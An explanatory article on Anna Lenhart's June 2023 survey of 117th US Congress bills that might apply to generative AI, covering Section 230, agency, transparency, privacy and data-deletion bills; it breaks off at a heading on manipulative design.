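# Anna Lenhart's 2023 report on bills in the 117th US Congress that bear on generative AI

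## Why the report was written: technology bills and the arrival of ChatGPT, 2021 to April 2023

Anna Lenhart's *Federal AI Legislation* surveys bills from the US Congress of 2021 and 2022 that might have applied to generative AI, meaning software that makes new text, images, audio or video from patterns in existing content. Lenhart, who had spent about three years as a technology aide in the House of Representatives, published the survey in June 2023 as a fellow of the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics (IDDP) at George Washington University. Most of the bills deal with online platforms, privacy or competition, and most predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each bill, Lenhart asked whether its definitions would still cover tools like ChatGPT or the image generator DALL-E.

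None of these bills reached the president, and they lapsed when the 117th Congress's two-year term ended in January 2023. Lenhart collected them in response to a complaint, common in the press in early 2023, that Congress had nothing to show on AI. How well they answer that complaint depends on how much credit Congress deserves for bills it didn't pass.

### How a bill becomes law

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. It then goes to the committee that handles its subject, and most bills get no further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair picks the ones that get attention. The committee can choose to hold a hearing to take evidence from witnesses. The most important step is the markup, a meeting at which members amend the text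 and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

A bill that gets through markup goes on a calendar, where it may stay until the term ends. In the House, the leaders of the majority party largely decide which bills get a vote, and they can choose a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where senators can debate it indefinitely unless three-fifths of them, usually 60 of the 100, vote to stop. A bill with 55 supporters can therefore fail without a final vote. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign or veto it.

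All of this has to happen within a single two-year Congress. Bills that haven't passed by the end of it lapse, and a sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce the bill and start over in committee. Sponsors of stalled bills therefore often try to attach them to bills Congress can hardly avoid passing, such as the annual defense authorization or the year-end spending package (the omnibus).

### Section 230 and covered platforms

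Several of the bills take their key term, "interactive computer service" (ICS), from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under the statute, an ICS is roughly any service that lets many people connect to a server. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples. Section 230 bars courts from treating the provider or user of an ICS as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied. If a user defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user but generally not Meta, Facebook's owner.

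The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create. Many courts ask whether the company materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. In a housing discrimination case against Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that the protection covered the site's open text box, where people described the roommate they wanted, but not its search and email systems, which were designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

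Chatbots don't fit this scheme well. No user wrote the output, but the software produced it from a user's prompt and a large amount of other people's text. Some lawyers conclude that the output is the company's own speech and gets no immunity. Others compare a chatbot to a search engine, and courts have protected search engines for the results and snippets they display. In April 2023 the Washington think tank ITIF urged Congress, in *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), to extend the protection to AI output by statute. By the end of that year, no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI output. The question was still disputed in January 2026, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), in which Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, sides with those who would deny AI companies immunity.

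That debate is mostly about who authored the output. Lenhart instead needed to know whether a chatbot is an ICS at all, because some bills place duties only on ICS providers. The statutory wording looks broad enough to include a chatbot that people reach over the internet, but Lenhart left that question to the courts.

Other bills define their own term, such as "covered platform" or "covered entity," to set which companies or services must obey the bill. Even a strict duty to publish safety audits doesn't apply to a company outside that definition.

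### What the 117th Congress tried to pass

Democrats controlled the House, the Senate and the White House from early 2021. A long House Judiciary Committee investigation had just ended in accusations of anticompetitive practices against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, and members of both parties were worried about privacy and children's mental health. The committee approved a group of antitrust bills in June 2021. In early 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee sent two competition bills to the full Senate: the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, aimed at platforms that favor their own products, and the Open App Markets Act, aimed at Apple's and Google's app stores. Other members wrote the Kids Online Safety Act and several bills that would have made social media companies open their data to researchers.

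The House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022, to advance the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a general national privacy bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). Hendrix's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Clears Committee* (2022) reports that the two votes against came from California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Díaz Barragán. In August, 48 public interest groups wrote to Speaker Nancy Pelosi urging her to move the bill. But Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had complained of "major enforcement holes," and the House never voted on it. The House committee did not file its formal report until December 30, days before the term ended. The log in LegiScan's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) ends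 on that date, with the bill on the House calendar.

By then the omnibus had already passed without it. Sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act had pushed until the last minute to get their bill into the package. According to Bloomberg Government's *Outlook for Big Tech Bills Dims as Omnibus Excludes Key Measures* (2022), Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the senior Republican on Energy and Commerce, was among those who blocked it. She held out for the ADPPA because it would protect adults as well as children. Senator Roger Wicker, who had promoted the ADPPA in the Senate, also blocked the children's bill, and Congress passed neither.

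Technology companies lobbied hard against the competition bills. They told Democrats that the bills would hurt marginalized groups and weaken online privacy, and they talked to Republicans about free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Big Tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades* (2022). Observers quoted in Axios' *Tech legislation's 2022 scorecard* (2022) blamed party divisions and disagreement over substance, as well as lobbying, for the bills' failure.

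Congress did pass some smaller measures. *December 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Cramer, 2023) lists higher filing fees for large mergers, a requirement that online marketplaces collect and disclose information about high-volume sellers, and a ban on TikTok on federal executive agencies' devices. That year's defense authorization also included a version of the Advancing American AI Act, which deals with how federal agencies adopt AI for their own use.

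### Lenhart's explanation for the failures

Lenhart saw much of this from the inside. She trained as a civil engineer, worked for years as a software developer for nonprofits, and then joined IBM's federal consulting business. There she led an AI ethics initiative, according to her staff biography, IDDP's *Anna Lenhart*, and worked on automated decision systems for agencies such as the Social Security Administration. This work convinced her that good practice inside companies would not be enough without legislation. A fellowship from TechCongress, a program that places technologists in congressional offices, took her to the House antitrust investigation under Representative David Cicilline. She had expected to work on algorithms and data rights, and she found that much of the conduct under investigation relied on algorithms anyway, as when Amazon's software gave its own products the best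 position on a page.

Lenhart was technology adviser to Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts during the 117th Congress, and left in early 2023. That February, she discussed the job with the editor of the online journal Tech Policy Press in a long interview published as *An Exit Interview with a Hill Staffer* (Hendrix, 2023). She said she was devastated that the main bills had failed, and gave several reasons why they did.

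One was that technology is not a "kitchen table issue." Voters call their representatives about inflation, health care or the war in Ukraine. Lenhart thinks monopolies and online disinformation make many of those problems worse, but few callers say so, and a member with limited time works on what callers raise.

The next obstacle was the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Democrats had passed a climate law in 2022 through budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending measures that needs only a simple majority. Technology policy mostly needs new rules for companies, which tax and spending measures alone cannot create. Lenhart did not think the parties were far apart in principle. She said that a handful of members from either party would all say yes if asked whether they wanted a privacy law, but that the coalition starts to break up when they get to the details.

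Lenhart also saw no agreement between the White House and congressional leaders on which privacy and online safety bills to pass. They had settled on and pushed a particular bill for each of infrastructure, climate and semiconductors, but on privacy and online safety the president gave speeches about the problem without telling Congress which bill to pass. Lobbying mattered too, in her account, partly because overworked aides cannot always check lobbyists' alarming claims about a bill.

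Finally, she argued that a big technology bill needs a "catalyzing event," and that Congress wastes the event if nobody has a bill written. She gave two examples. When the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in 2018, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook users' data, Congress had no well-discussed privacy bill to take up. When a former Facebook employee leaked internal documents in 2021, members had not yet written the Kids Online Safety Act or the two most ambitious transparency bills.

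Lenhart took part in the events she describes and had a stake in them. She helped write one of those transparency bills, the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, and Trahan sponsored at least three of the bills that the June 2023 report covers. Her explanation also fits some failures better than others. The Senate's 60-vote rule cannot be the direct reason the ADPPA stalled, since the bill never passed the House, where a majority is enough. The bill had finished text and a lopsided committee vote, but House leaders did not bring it to the floor, so her point about leadership looks stronger than her point about the Senate.

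### The New York Times article and the April 2023 list

When Lenhart gave that interview, an event of the kind she had described was already under way. ChatGPT had more than 30 million users within two months of its release, according to New York Times figures that LexisNexis (2023) repeated. On February 13, Goba (2023) reported in *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse*, an article for the news site Semafor, that the chatbot had Congress "playing catch up." A few days later, the Times published on its front page a disturbing conversation between its columnist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had called itself Sydney. Lenhart wrote in *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* (2024) that she had seen journalism catch lawmakers' attention before, but "this was different."

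On March 3 the Times ran "As A.I. Booms, Lawmakers Struggle to Understand the Technology," by Cecilia Kang and Adam Satariano. Lenhart objected to the article by name. She wrote that it suggested Congress had not proposed any law "to protect individuals or thwart the development of A.I.'s potentially dangerous aspects." Her quotation begins after the verb, so the word "propose" is her own. This matters because a complaint that Congress had proposed nothing is much easier to refute than a complaint that it had passed nothing.

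Lenhart's report began as a shared Google document. She first circulated it on April 12, 2023, describing it as "federal legislative proposals pertaining to generative AI." B Cavello and Eleanor Tursman, both former TechCongress fellows, helped her start it, and current and former congressional staff added to it over the following weeks. On April 21, she shared it with a wider audience in a Tech Policy Press article, *Roundup of Federal Legislative Proposals that Pertain to Generative AI* (2023), and invited readers to contribute.

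In the April post, Lenhart responded to a slightly different criticism, that Congress was not ready or not technically astute enough to regulate generative AI. She called this unfair to members who had written thoughtful proposals, and said it ignored how hard it is to get a bipartisan technology bill to the president. She then returned to the argument from her interview, that the sudden spread of generative AI might be the catalyzing event technology policy had lacked, and that this time the bills had already been written. She wanted staff to check whether the existing bills dealt with the risks, whether their definitions needed adjusting, and what was missing.

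Lenhart had pointed out to Hendrix that most of those bills applied to far more than "Big Tech," although politicians liked to present them as measures against it. The ADPPA applied to nearly any organization that collects personal data, including nonprofits, and many online safety bills would have covered travel sites with customer reviews.

The list is a good answer to the claim that Congress had proposed nothing, but not to the claim that it had enacted nothing. Lenhart called the bills "proposals" because none had reached the president's desk. The Advancing American AI Act is only a partial exception to the second claim, because it governs federal agencies and not companies that sell chatbots to the public. As of June 2025, Congress had still passed no law giving any agency broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*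 (2025).

The timing also slightly supports the critics. The new Congress had opened on January 3, 2023, so every unpassed bill from the previous one had expired two months before the Times article appeared. Sponsors could still reintroduce the text, but its value for AI policy depended on whether definitions written with social networks and data brokers in mind would subject a chatbot company to any requirements.

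## How the June 2023 report worked, and what it found on new agencies and transparency

To find out whether those definitions would cover a chatbot company, Lenhart reviewed each bill. For most of them, she summarized the requirements, quoted the clause defining who must comply, and gave her view of whether that clause covers generative AI tools. She considered both standalone tools, such as ChatGPT when someone opens it directly, and tools built into another product, such as a search engine or an email program. The difference matters because a bill that covers a social network with a built-in chatbot may not cover the same chatbot on its own website.

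For bills that apply only to interactive computer services, Lenhart usually gave two readings, one in case the courts decide that a generative AI tool is such a service and one in case they decide it isn't.

### Scope and categories

Lenhart limited the report to five risks: opacity and market power, discrimination, disclosure of personal information, manipulation, and the creation and spread of harmful content. She left out intellectual property (including copyright), the semiconductor supply chain, media literacy, financial services, the workforce and national security, though she noted that Congress was addressing generative AI in those areas too. She also left out privacy bills for single sectors, such as health or student data, and most of the bills to amend Section 230. In her interview with Hendrix, she had guessed that there might be more than a hundred Section 230 bills.

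The bills that remained fall into five categories.

| Category | Bills listed | Problem the bills address |
|---|---|---|
| Creation of new agencies | 3 | Government lacks the staff and powers to keep rules up to date |
| Risk assessment and transparency | 11 | Outsiders can't see how companies design and test their systems |
| Data protection | 11 | Companies collect, reveal or misuse personal information |
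| Product design | 6 | Interfaces and business models manipulate users |
| Competition in digital markets | 2 | A few companies control cloud computing and also compete with their customers |

That makes 33 listings and 32 distinct bills, because the Kids Online Safety Act appears under both transparency and product design. A House bill and its Senate companion count as one.

The report has no category for the government's own use of AI or for funding of AI research. Lenhart mentions public computing for researchers only in a closing question on competition, where she asks how far the proposed National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a publicly funded pool of computing power, would offset the dominance of the big cloud companies.

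Within each category, Lenhart tried to order the bills by their relevance to generative AI and the attention they had received in Congress, such as hearings and markups. She gave no scores, and the order is rough. For example, the Kids Online Safety Act comes fifth among the transparency bills, although a committee had approved it and she thought it would cover most generative AI tools.

### The three agency bills

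Lenhart argued that a new regulator is needed because ways of collecting and using data change faster than Congress legislates. Without an agency that can update the rules, she argued, companies would decide how the technology develops. She pointed out that the United States already has dedicated regulators for airplanes, medical devices and energy. All three bills would let a new agency hire technical staff and write binding rules by notice and comment, the standard procedure in which an agency publishes a draft and takes public comments before issuing the final version.

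The Digital Platform Commission Act would have commissioners oversee "digital platforms." It defines these as online services that act as intermediaries between users, and between users and sellers (including the service itself when it sells directly). This definition fits generative AI tools poorly, although the June 2023 report introduces the agency proposals as covering them. A person talking to a chatbot isn't obviously dealing with anyone through an intermediary. When the bill returned in the next Congress with a slightly different definition, Lenhart wrote in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (2023) that a service in which one user uses a chatbot "may evade coverage."

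The other two bills concern data. Each would create an agency under a director, but they treat public data in opposite ways. The Data Protection Act's list of high-risk practices includes "a systematic processing of publicly accessible data on a large scale," which fairly describes training a language model on text from the web. The Online Privacy Act would forbid companies to process personal information in ways that discriminate in areas such as employment, credit and housing. But its definition of personal information excludes publicly available information, so much of what a developer collects for training could fall outside it.

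Lenhart asked lawmakers considering these bills whether an independent commission or a department under a secretary would work better, how broad its jurisdiction should be, and whether it should concentrate on high-risk or especially significant platforms. She was also concerned about overlap with existing agencies. The Food and Drug Administration already oversees AI in medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration oversees driver assistance, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices. A new agency would need a way to share information with them and use their expertise. It would also need laws to enforce, and the three bills differ in how much direction they give.

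Winning political support for the three bills was harder than designing them. Every sponsor Lenhart names for them is a Democrat, and she had told Hendrix that Republicans were not keen to fund either a new agency or a new bureau at the FTC. Their reluctance also affects the transparency bills, because government staff have to write the disclosure rules and read what companies submit. One of those bills, the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, would have created a new FTC bureau with 500 employees, according to the *Section-by-Section*, a summary from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Trahan.

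### One chatbot under four transparency bills

Four of the transparency bills would treat a chatbot on a company's own website quite differently from the same model built into a large social network's app.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require impact assessments for automated systems involved in "critical decisions," such as those about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. Where the model runs matters little. Using it to screen loan applicants could require an assessment, but asking the chatbot for a poem would not, on either the website or the social network. The company would have to assess the system both before and after putting it into use. Among other things, it would compare the system with the process it replaces, test its performance and privacy risks, and consider whether some uses need limits or a ban. It would also have to keep records of the data behind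 the system and explain any required step that it found infeasible.

Lenhart's reading is most open to challenge on the Kids Online Safety Act. She quoted its definition of a covered platform as a social media service, social network, video game, messaging application, video streaming service or educational service, "or an online platform that connects to the internet," if minors use it or probably will. She concluded that the "online platform" phrase would likely cover most generative AI tools, and read on its own, it appears to.

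But the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2022), in the version that the Commerce Committee reported that December and Lenhart quoted, limits the term "online platform" to a service that "primarily provides a community forum for user generated content." A standalone chatbot doesn't primarily do that. Its maker would have a good argument that the bill doesn't apply, although a court might still decide that a chatbot popular for homework is an "educational service," a term the bill leaves undefined. The social network in the example has no such argument, because the definition lists social networks by name.

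Lenhart's conclusion fits the original bill much better. The *Kids Online Safety Act* (U.S. Senate, 2022), which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced in February, covered any "commercial software application or electronic service that connects to the internet" that minors were likely to use. That wording easily covers a commercial chatbot. Tech Policy Press' *Considering KOSA* also describes the scope as broad, extending to for-profit platforms that minors are likely to use. But the sponsors were thinking of social media, and a summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn describes the bill as setting requirements for social media platforms.

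The stakes are high because this bill has the most demanding duties of the four. Its central provision is a duty of care toward users aged 16 or younger. In the February version, a platform had a duty "to prevent and mitigate" heightened risks of harm to minors from material on the platform or from using it. The committee changed this to a duty to take "reasonable measures" in designing and operating its products. The harms include:

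- suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance use disorders
- addiction-like patterns of use
- violence, bullying and harassment
- sexual exploitation
- the marketing of drugs, tobacco, gambling or alcohol
- predatory or deceptive marketing and other financial harms

For a chatbot, such a duty would affect how the company trains and tests the model, since a harmful answer to a teenager comes from the product rather than from another user. The committee's version would also give minors settings to limit who can contact them, which matter little in a conversation with software, and settings to limit their time on the service, which would work for a chatbot too. The most protective settings would be on by default for minors, and parental controls would be on by default for children aged 12 or younger. Platforms averaging at least 10 million monthly users in the United States would have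 to publish a yearly report on risks to minors, based on an independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data.

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would make platforms share data with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation and the FTC had approved. Lenhart thought it would probably not cover standalone generative AI tools, and the full text supports her. To count as a platform under the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2022), a service must let people create accounts to share and view user-generated content, let users see what others post, and serve primarily as a medium for that content and for advertising. A chatbot that answers one person at a time doesn't meet these conditions. The bill also covers only platforms that had at least 50 million monthly users in the United States for most of the past year, a threshold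 Lenhart didn't quote.

The bill would cover a social network above that size, so researchers could ask for data on how AI-generated posts spread there. It's less clear whether they could study private conversations with the network's own chatbot, because the bill excludes private messages "between users" but defines a user as a person.

Lenhart wrote that the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act's effect on a generative AI tool would depend on whether the tool is an interactive computer service (ICS). If it isn't, the bill would still require social networks to consider AI-generated material when they assess their risks. If it is, the tool might face duties that depend on its size, including public transparency reports, complaint systems, risk assessments, independent audits and access for researchers.

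However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022* (2022) sets further conditions. An ICS counts as a "hosting service" only if it stores information that users provide, at their request, and its owner is above a low financial threshold. A chatbot that saves conversations might qualify. To be a "covered platform," the service must also have 10 million monthly users in the United States and disseminate information to the public. Users' information is disseminated to the public when the service makes it available, at the user's request, to a potentially unlimited number of people. An ordinary chatbot conversation stays between the user and the company. A button for publishing conversations might change that, but the bill makes an exception for minor features that can't work without the main service.

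So even if a court ruled that chatbots are ICSs, most of the bill's duties would probably not apply to the standalone tool. The social network would have to meet them. If it had more than 66 million monthly users, it would be a "large covered platform," subject to yearly independent audits and reports on systemic risks such as illegal content, discrimination and manipulation that harms elections or public health.

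### Watermarks and the remaining transparency bills

The DEEP FAKES Accountability Act would apply to anyone who makes a deceptive, technologically advanced imitation of a person and intends to distribute it online or knows it will end up there, so its coverage doesn't depend on a definition of platforms. That person would have to embed a digital watermark identifying the file as altered and add other disclosures.

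Software makers would have a separate duty. If a company reasonably believes that people will use its software to produce deep fakes, the software must be able to insert the watermark and disclosures. The maker of a face-swapping app would have trouble denying that belief, but the maker of a general image generator could more plausibly say that it had other uses in mind. The clause Lenhart quotes also requires only that the software be able to add a watermark, which leaves adding it to users, and those who want to deceive people have good reason not to.

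Two of the other bills would easily apply to chatbot companies. The FTC Whistleblower Act would let their employees report illegal conduct to the FTC, and the TLDR Act would require them to summarize their terms of service briefly, in a standard format. Under a third bill, from Senator Rob Portman, an organization that uses AI in a decision covered by civil rights law would have the same liability for discrimination as if it had made the decision without AI.

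The Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act has a similar purpose but a narrower reach. It would prohibit algorithmic processes that aren't "safe and effective," and it counts unjustified discriminatory outcomes as unsafe. Lenhart thought generative AI would meet the bill's definition of an algorithmic process. But the bill applies only to online platforms that provide a "community forum" for user content, and she warned that the maker of a standalone tool could argue it doesn't provide one. The Kids Online Safety Act uses nearly the same phrase, but she didn't discuss it there.

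The last two bills, the PACT Act and the PROMISE Act, are about content moderation, and how they apply to a chatbot again depends on whether it is an ICS. If it is, the PACT Act would require its provider to take complaints and publish reports on illegal content and content that breaks its policies. Even if it isn't, the bill would affect AI-generated material on other sites. A service that knew it was hosting illegal content would generally have four days to remove it or lose Section 230 protection for it. The PROMISE Act would make companies publish their moderation policies and follow them.

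### What the transparency bills left open

Lenhart was mainly concerned that the required reports might not mean much if these bills were extended to chatbots. For example, a social network can count the posts it removes, but a chatbot company mostly prevents content from appearing by training the model to refuse some requests. Counting refusals wouldn't give a regulator the same information. She advised lawmakers to decide what they wanted the reports to achieve, to clarify the text if they meant to include standalone tools, and to have the FTC take context into account if they kept broad definitions.

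She also asked whether companies could disclose how they train and red-team their models. Red-teaming means having testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The public, outside researchers and regulators need different kinds of information, and publishing too much could harm privacy or security. She left the question to lawmakers rather than proposing a rule.

That October Lenhart was more direct, writing that none of the previous Congress's transparency and risk assessment bills had included specifics on training data or red-teaming for general-purpose AI. Some had come close. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required records of the data behind a system, but only for critical decisions. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists red-teaming among the measures that large platforms might report under the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, but those platforms were social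 networks. Lenhart also wrote in October that the bills on researcher access had all focused on social media, though in June she had described the research program in the Kids Online Safety Act as giving access to data from generative AI tools.

### How reliable the readings are

Lenhart interpreted the bills herself. She called her readings a "best understanding based on congressional intent" and acknowledged that no court had interpreted the bills, which courts could do only if the bills became law. Her wording is mostly cautious, and she often uses "likely" and "may."

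Most sponsors wrote their bills before ChatGPT existed and had no view on whether to cover it, so their intent is an unreliable guide and a court would have to rely heavily on the definitions. These often refer to further definitions elsewhere in the bill. Lenhart warned readers about these cross-references, recommended an online tool for tracing them, and said that she had focused on the key definitions. That focus probably explains what she missed in the Kids Online Safety Act, and perhaps the conditions she left out of her account of the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act.

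Her work for Trahan and Cicilline is another reason for care, since the report covers bills that each of them sponsored, including the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act. She had discussed this work in her February interview with Hendrix but did not mention it in the June report. The report includes a disclaimer that listing a bill is not an endorsement. That is fair, since the entries explain the bills without urging anyone to pass them, but readers can't learn from it that Lenhart helped write one of them.

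She shows little sign of having favored those bills. She placed the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act sixth in its category and said its reach depended on a question that courts hadn't settled. Her experience as an aide also helped her see how much can depend on a phrase like "community forum," and she used that knowledge to explain why several bills would probably not cover standalone tools. She is more likely to have been biased toward her main argument, that Congress had already proposed ways to regulate this technology. Her two doubtful readings both make a bill look more applicable to chatbots than its text supports. Anyone relying on one of her findings should check it against the bill's full definitions section.

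## What the report found on privacy, product design and competition

Lenhart called the 11 privacy bills perhaps the hardest to assess. Whether they apply to a chatbot depends more on what counts as personal data than on what kind of service the chatbot is, which is usually the deciding question for the transparency bills. She had three risks in mind: a chatbot's answer can disclose someone's personal information; users' prompts can reveal sensitive things about them, much as search queries do; and a company can process personal information in a way that discriminates against people or otherwise harms them.

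The general privacy bills mostly protect information that identifies a person or device, or that someone could reasonably link to one. A prompt typed into a logged-in account easily meets that test. Lenhart thought a company might fall outside some of the bills entirely if it truly separated prompts from users and collected no device identifiers. It is harder to tell whether the bills cover training data, because developers take much of it from the public web and several of the bills exclude information that is already public. In mid-2023 outsiders also knew only in general terms what data companies had used to train their models.

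### An illness inferred from public posts

In an invented example, a woman has posted on one public site about giving up running, on another about numbness in her hands, and on a third about the waiting times at a clinic. She has never said publicly that she is ill. A stranger asks a chatbot about her by name, and it replies that she probably has multiple sclerosis. The bills differ on whether they protect a diagnosis inferred from public posts.

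Lenhart read the ADPPA as protecting the diagnosis, and the text that the House committee reported, as published on Congress.gov, supports that reading. The bill does not protect "publicly available information," which includes posts on a website open to everyone, even if the site charges a fee or requires a login. It also does not protect inferences drawn only from several independent public sources, unless those inferences reveal "sensitive covered data," which includes anything that describes or reveals a person's health.

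The sponsors added the exclusion for inferences when they introduced the bill in June 2022, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2022). The exclusion protects the woman by limiting an exemption for companies, but a chatbot could still infer from the same posts that she used to like running.

The company could then process the diagnosis only as far as necessary for a purpose the bill allows. One such purpose is to provide a product requested by the person the data describes, but here a stranger made the request. The company would probably argue that it was fulfilling the stranger's order, which the bill also allows.

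The *Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act* (COPRA), a 2021 Senate bill sponsored by Maria Cantwell, would protect the woman more strongly. Lenhart relied on a clause that excludes "information derived from publicly available information" from the bill's definition of publicly available information. The full bill goes further than she indicated, because it also protects posts on public websites, although a company may process public information without consent and may refuse to correct or delete it. Neither exception applies to the diagnosis, because the chatbot derived it. The company would generally need the woman's express consent, and it couldn't realistically get that in advance from everyone whose name a user might type.

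The two Republican bills might not protect her. Senators Roger Wicker and Marsha Blackburn proposed the *Setting an American Framework to Ensure Data Access, Transparency, and Accountability Act* (2021), or SAFE DATA Act. Lenhart observed that its exclusion for public information clearly covers anything posted openly on a social network or forum, however sensitive. The bill has no clause on inferences, so the company could say that it had only combined public facts. But the woman could reasonably reply that the exclusion covers information that is "widely available to the general public," and her diagnosis isn't available anywhere. If a court agreed with her, the bill would generally require her express consent too.

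Senator Jerry Moran's Consumer Data Privacy and Security Act similarly excludes government records, widely distributed media and anything a person voluntarily discloses to the public. Lenhart thought sensitive inferences from such material might fall outside the bill. The woman could make the same argument against that reading.

| Bill | The woman's public posts | The inferred illness |
|---|---|---|
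| ADPPA | Outside the bill | Protected as sensitive data |
| COPRA | Protected, with weaker duties | Protected, generally with a need for consent |
| SAFE DATA Act | Outside the bill | Unclear, with no clause on inferences |
| Consumer Data Privacy and Security Act | Outside the bill | Unclear, and perhaps outside |

The ADPPA's protection is less clear when the chatbot's answer is wrong. If the woman is healthy, the chatbot hasn't obviously "revealed" anything about her, though a false diagnosis could hurt her as much as a true one. COPRA handles this better because it counts "assumptions, or conclusions" about a person as derived data. Lenhart asked lawmakers to decide whether they wanted to protect a chatbot's outputs even when the training data was public or anonymous and, if so, to make sure their definitions covered those outputs.

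### Prompts and the duty of loyalty

Senator Brian Schatz's Data Care Act would protect users by giving companies a narrow duty of care and a broader duty of loyalty. The duty of care would require companies to secure users' identifying data and report breaches of sensitive data. The duty of loyalty would bar a company from using identifying data, or anything derived from it, to benefit itself to the user's detriment if the use would also cause the user foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or if a reasonable user would find it unexpected and highly offensive.

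Lenhart thought that a prompt would count as identifying data, and concluded that the bill would prohibit a chatbot answer that caused that level of harm. Her conclusion leaves out the bill's requirement that the company benefit. Suppose a user mentions being behind on rent, and the chatbot recommends an expensive lender that pays the company for referrals. The company has used the prompt for its own gain, and the financial harm is easy to foresee. If the chatbot gives the user the wrong dose of a medicine, the harm may be worse, but the company gains nothing from the mistake. The company could be said to profit from every conversation, but the bill seems aimed at conflicts of interest rather than errors. The bill also protects only users, so it would not help the woman in the earlier example.

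Lenhart asked whether the duties of care in these bills were adequate for generative AI, how the government should enforce them, and how they would affect free expression and access to information. A company liable for harmful answers has a reason to refuse many harmless questions.

Other bills would regulate the collection of prompts. Representative Suzan DelBene's Information Transparency and Personal Data Control Act sets out when companies must let people opt in or out, and Blackburn's BROWSER Act would require users to opt in before a company uses their sensitive information. Both count browsing history and its "functional equivalent" as sensitive, and Lenhart thought this would likely include prompts. A bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Kennedy covers public websites and apps, but its definition also lists services such as social networks and search engines, so Lenhart warned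 that a court might apply it to a chatbot only if the chatbot was a search engine.

Two bills would amend the existing children's privacy law. Representative Kathy Castor's bill would bar services that appeal to children from processing their data in ways that harm their well-being. Lenhart read this as making a company responsible for how its chatbot answers a child. A bill from Senators Ed Markey and Bill Cassidy would cover services that minors are reasonably likely to use. She thought it would cover many existing tools, because students use them for schoolwork.

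The ADPPA would bar companies from processing personal data in ways that deny people equal enjoyment of goods or services because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. It would also require yearly impact assessments of algorithms that pose a consequential risk of harm. This requirement would apply only to companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue and data on more than 5 million people or devices, including sensitive data on more than 200,000. COPRA would require yearly assessments of algorithms used for decisions about housing, education, jobs or credit. Assessments under both bills would have to address training data, but neither bill would require one merely because a company offers a general chatbot. The SAFE DATA Act mostly restates companies' duty to obey existing civil rights law.

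### Deleting training data

Several of the privacy bills would let people have their data deleted, and Lenhart asked whether this right extends to the data used to train a model. Training a language model adjusts a very large set of numbers rather than storing the text as separate records, so deleting a post from the company's files doesn't remove what the model learned from it. Retraining the model without the post may be possible but is expensive.

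The bills differ on when cost excuses a company from deleting data. The ADPPA's right to deletion wouldn't apply to public posts, but it would apply to prompts that a company had kept for training. The company could refuse a request that was "demonstrably impracticable or prohibitively costly" if it explained why, and the FTC could add exceptions as technology changed. The SAFE DATA Act would excuse "disproportionate effort" and let the company de-identify data instead of deleting it. COPRA has no exception for cost. It would let a company refuse if deletion was "demonstrably impossible," which would be hard to show if the company could retrain its model. Like the ADPPA, it would also let a company refuse to delete public information.

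Lenhart thought the ADPPA might treat companies that train on licensed or other non-public data as third parties. Those third parties would also have to register with the FTC if they made money from processing the data of more than 5 million people without having collected it from them directly. People could use a single "Do Not Collect" mechanism to tell all registered companies to delete their data within 30 days.

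Deleting the woman's diagnosis is a different problem, because the chatbot may generate it again each time someone asks. The company would have to stop the chatbot from answering such questions about her. Lenhart found it unclear whether the SAFE DATA Act or Moran's bill would give people any right to erase information, true or false, that a tool had generated about them. The Clean Slate for Kids Online Act would let people delete data that children's services collected about them when they were young. Lenhart saw a gap here too, because training data may include what adults posted about their children, and she asked the sponsors to clarify whether they meant to cover those posts.

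Lenhart also asked who must act when one company builds an application on another's model. Suppose a small firm offers a diet app that sends its users' prompts to a large AI company, and a user asks the firm to delete everything. Under COPRA and the SAFE DATA Act, the AI company would be a "service provider" if it handled the prompts only on the firm's behalf. It wouldn't have to answer the user directly, but it would have to delete the prompts, as far as practicable, once the request reached it.

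If the AI company also used the prompts to train its own models, it would be harder to classify the company as a service provider. Under the ADPPA, a company that decides for itself why and how to process data has the full duties of a covered entity. None of this would cover the data that trained the original model, which the AI company collected for its own purposes before the app existed. The user would have to ask the AI company about that data separately, and the exclusions for public information would apply.

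### Manipulative design

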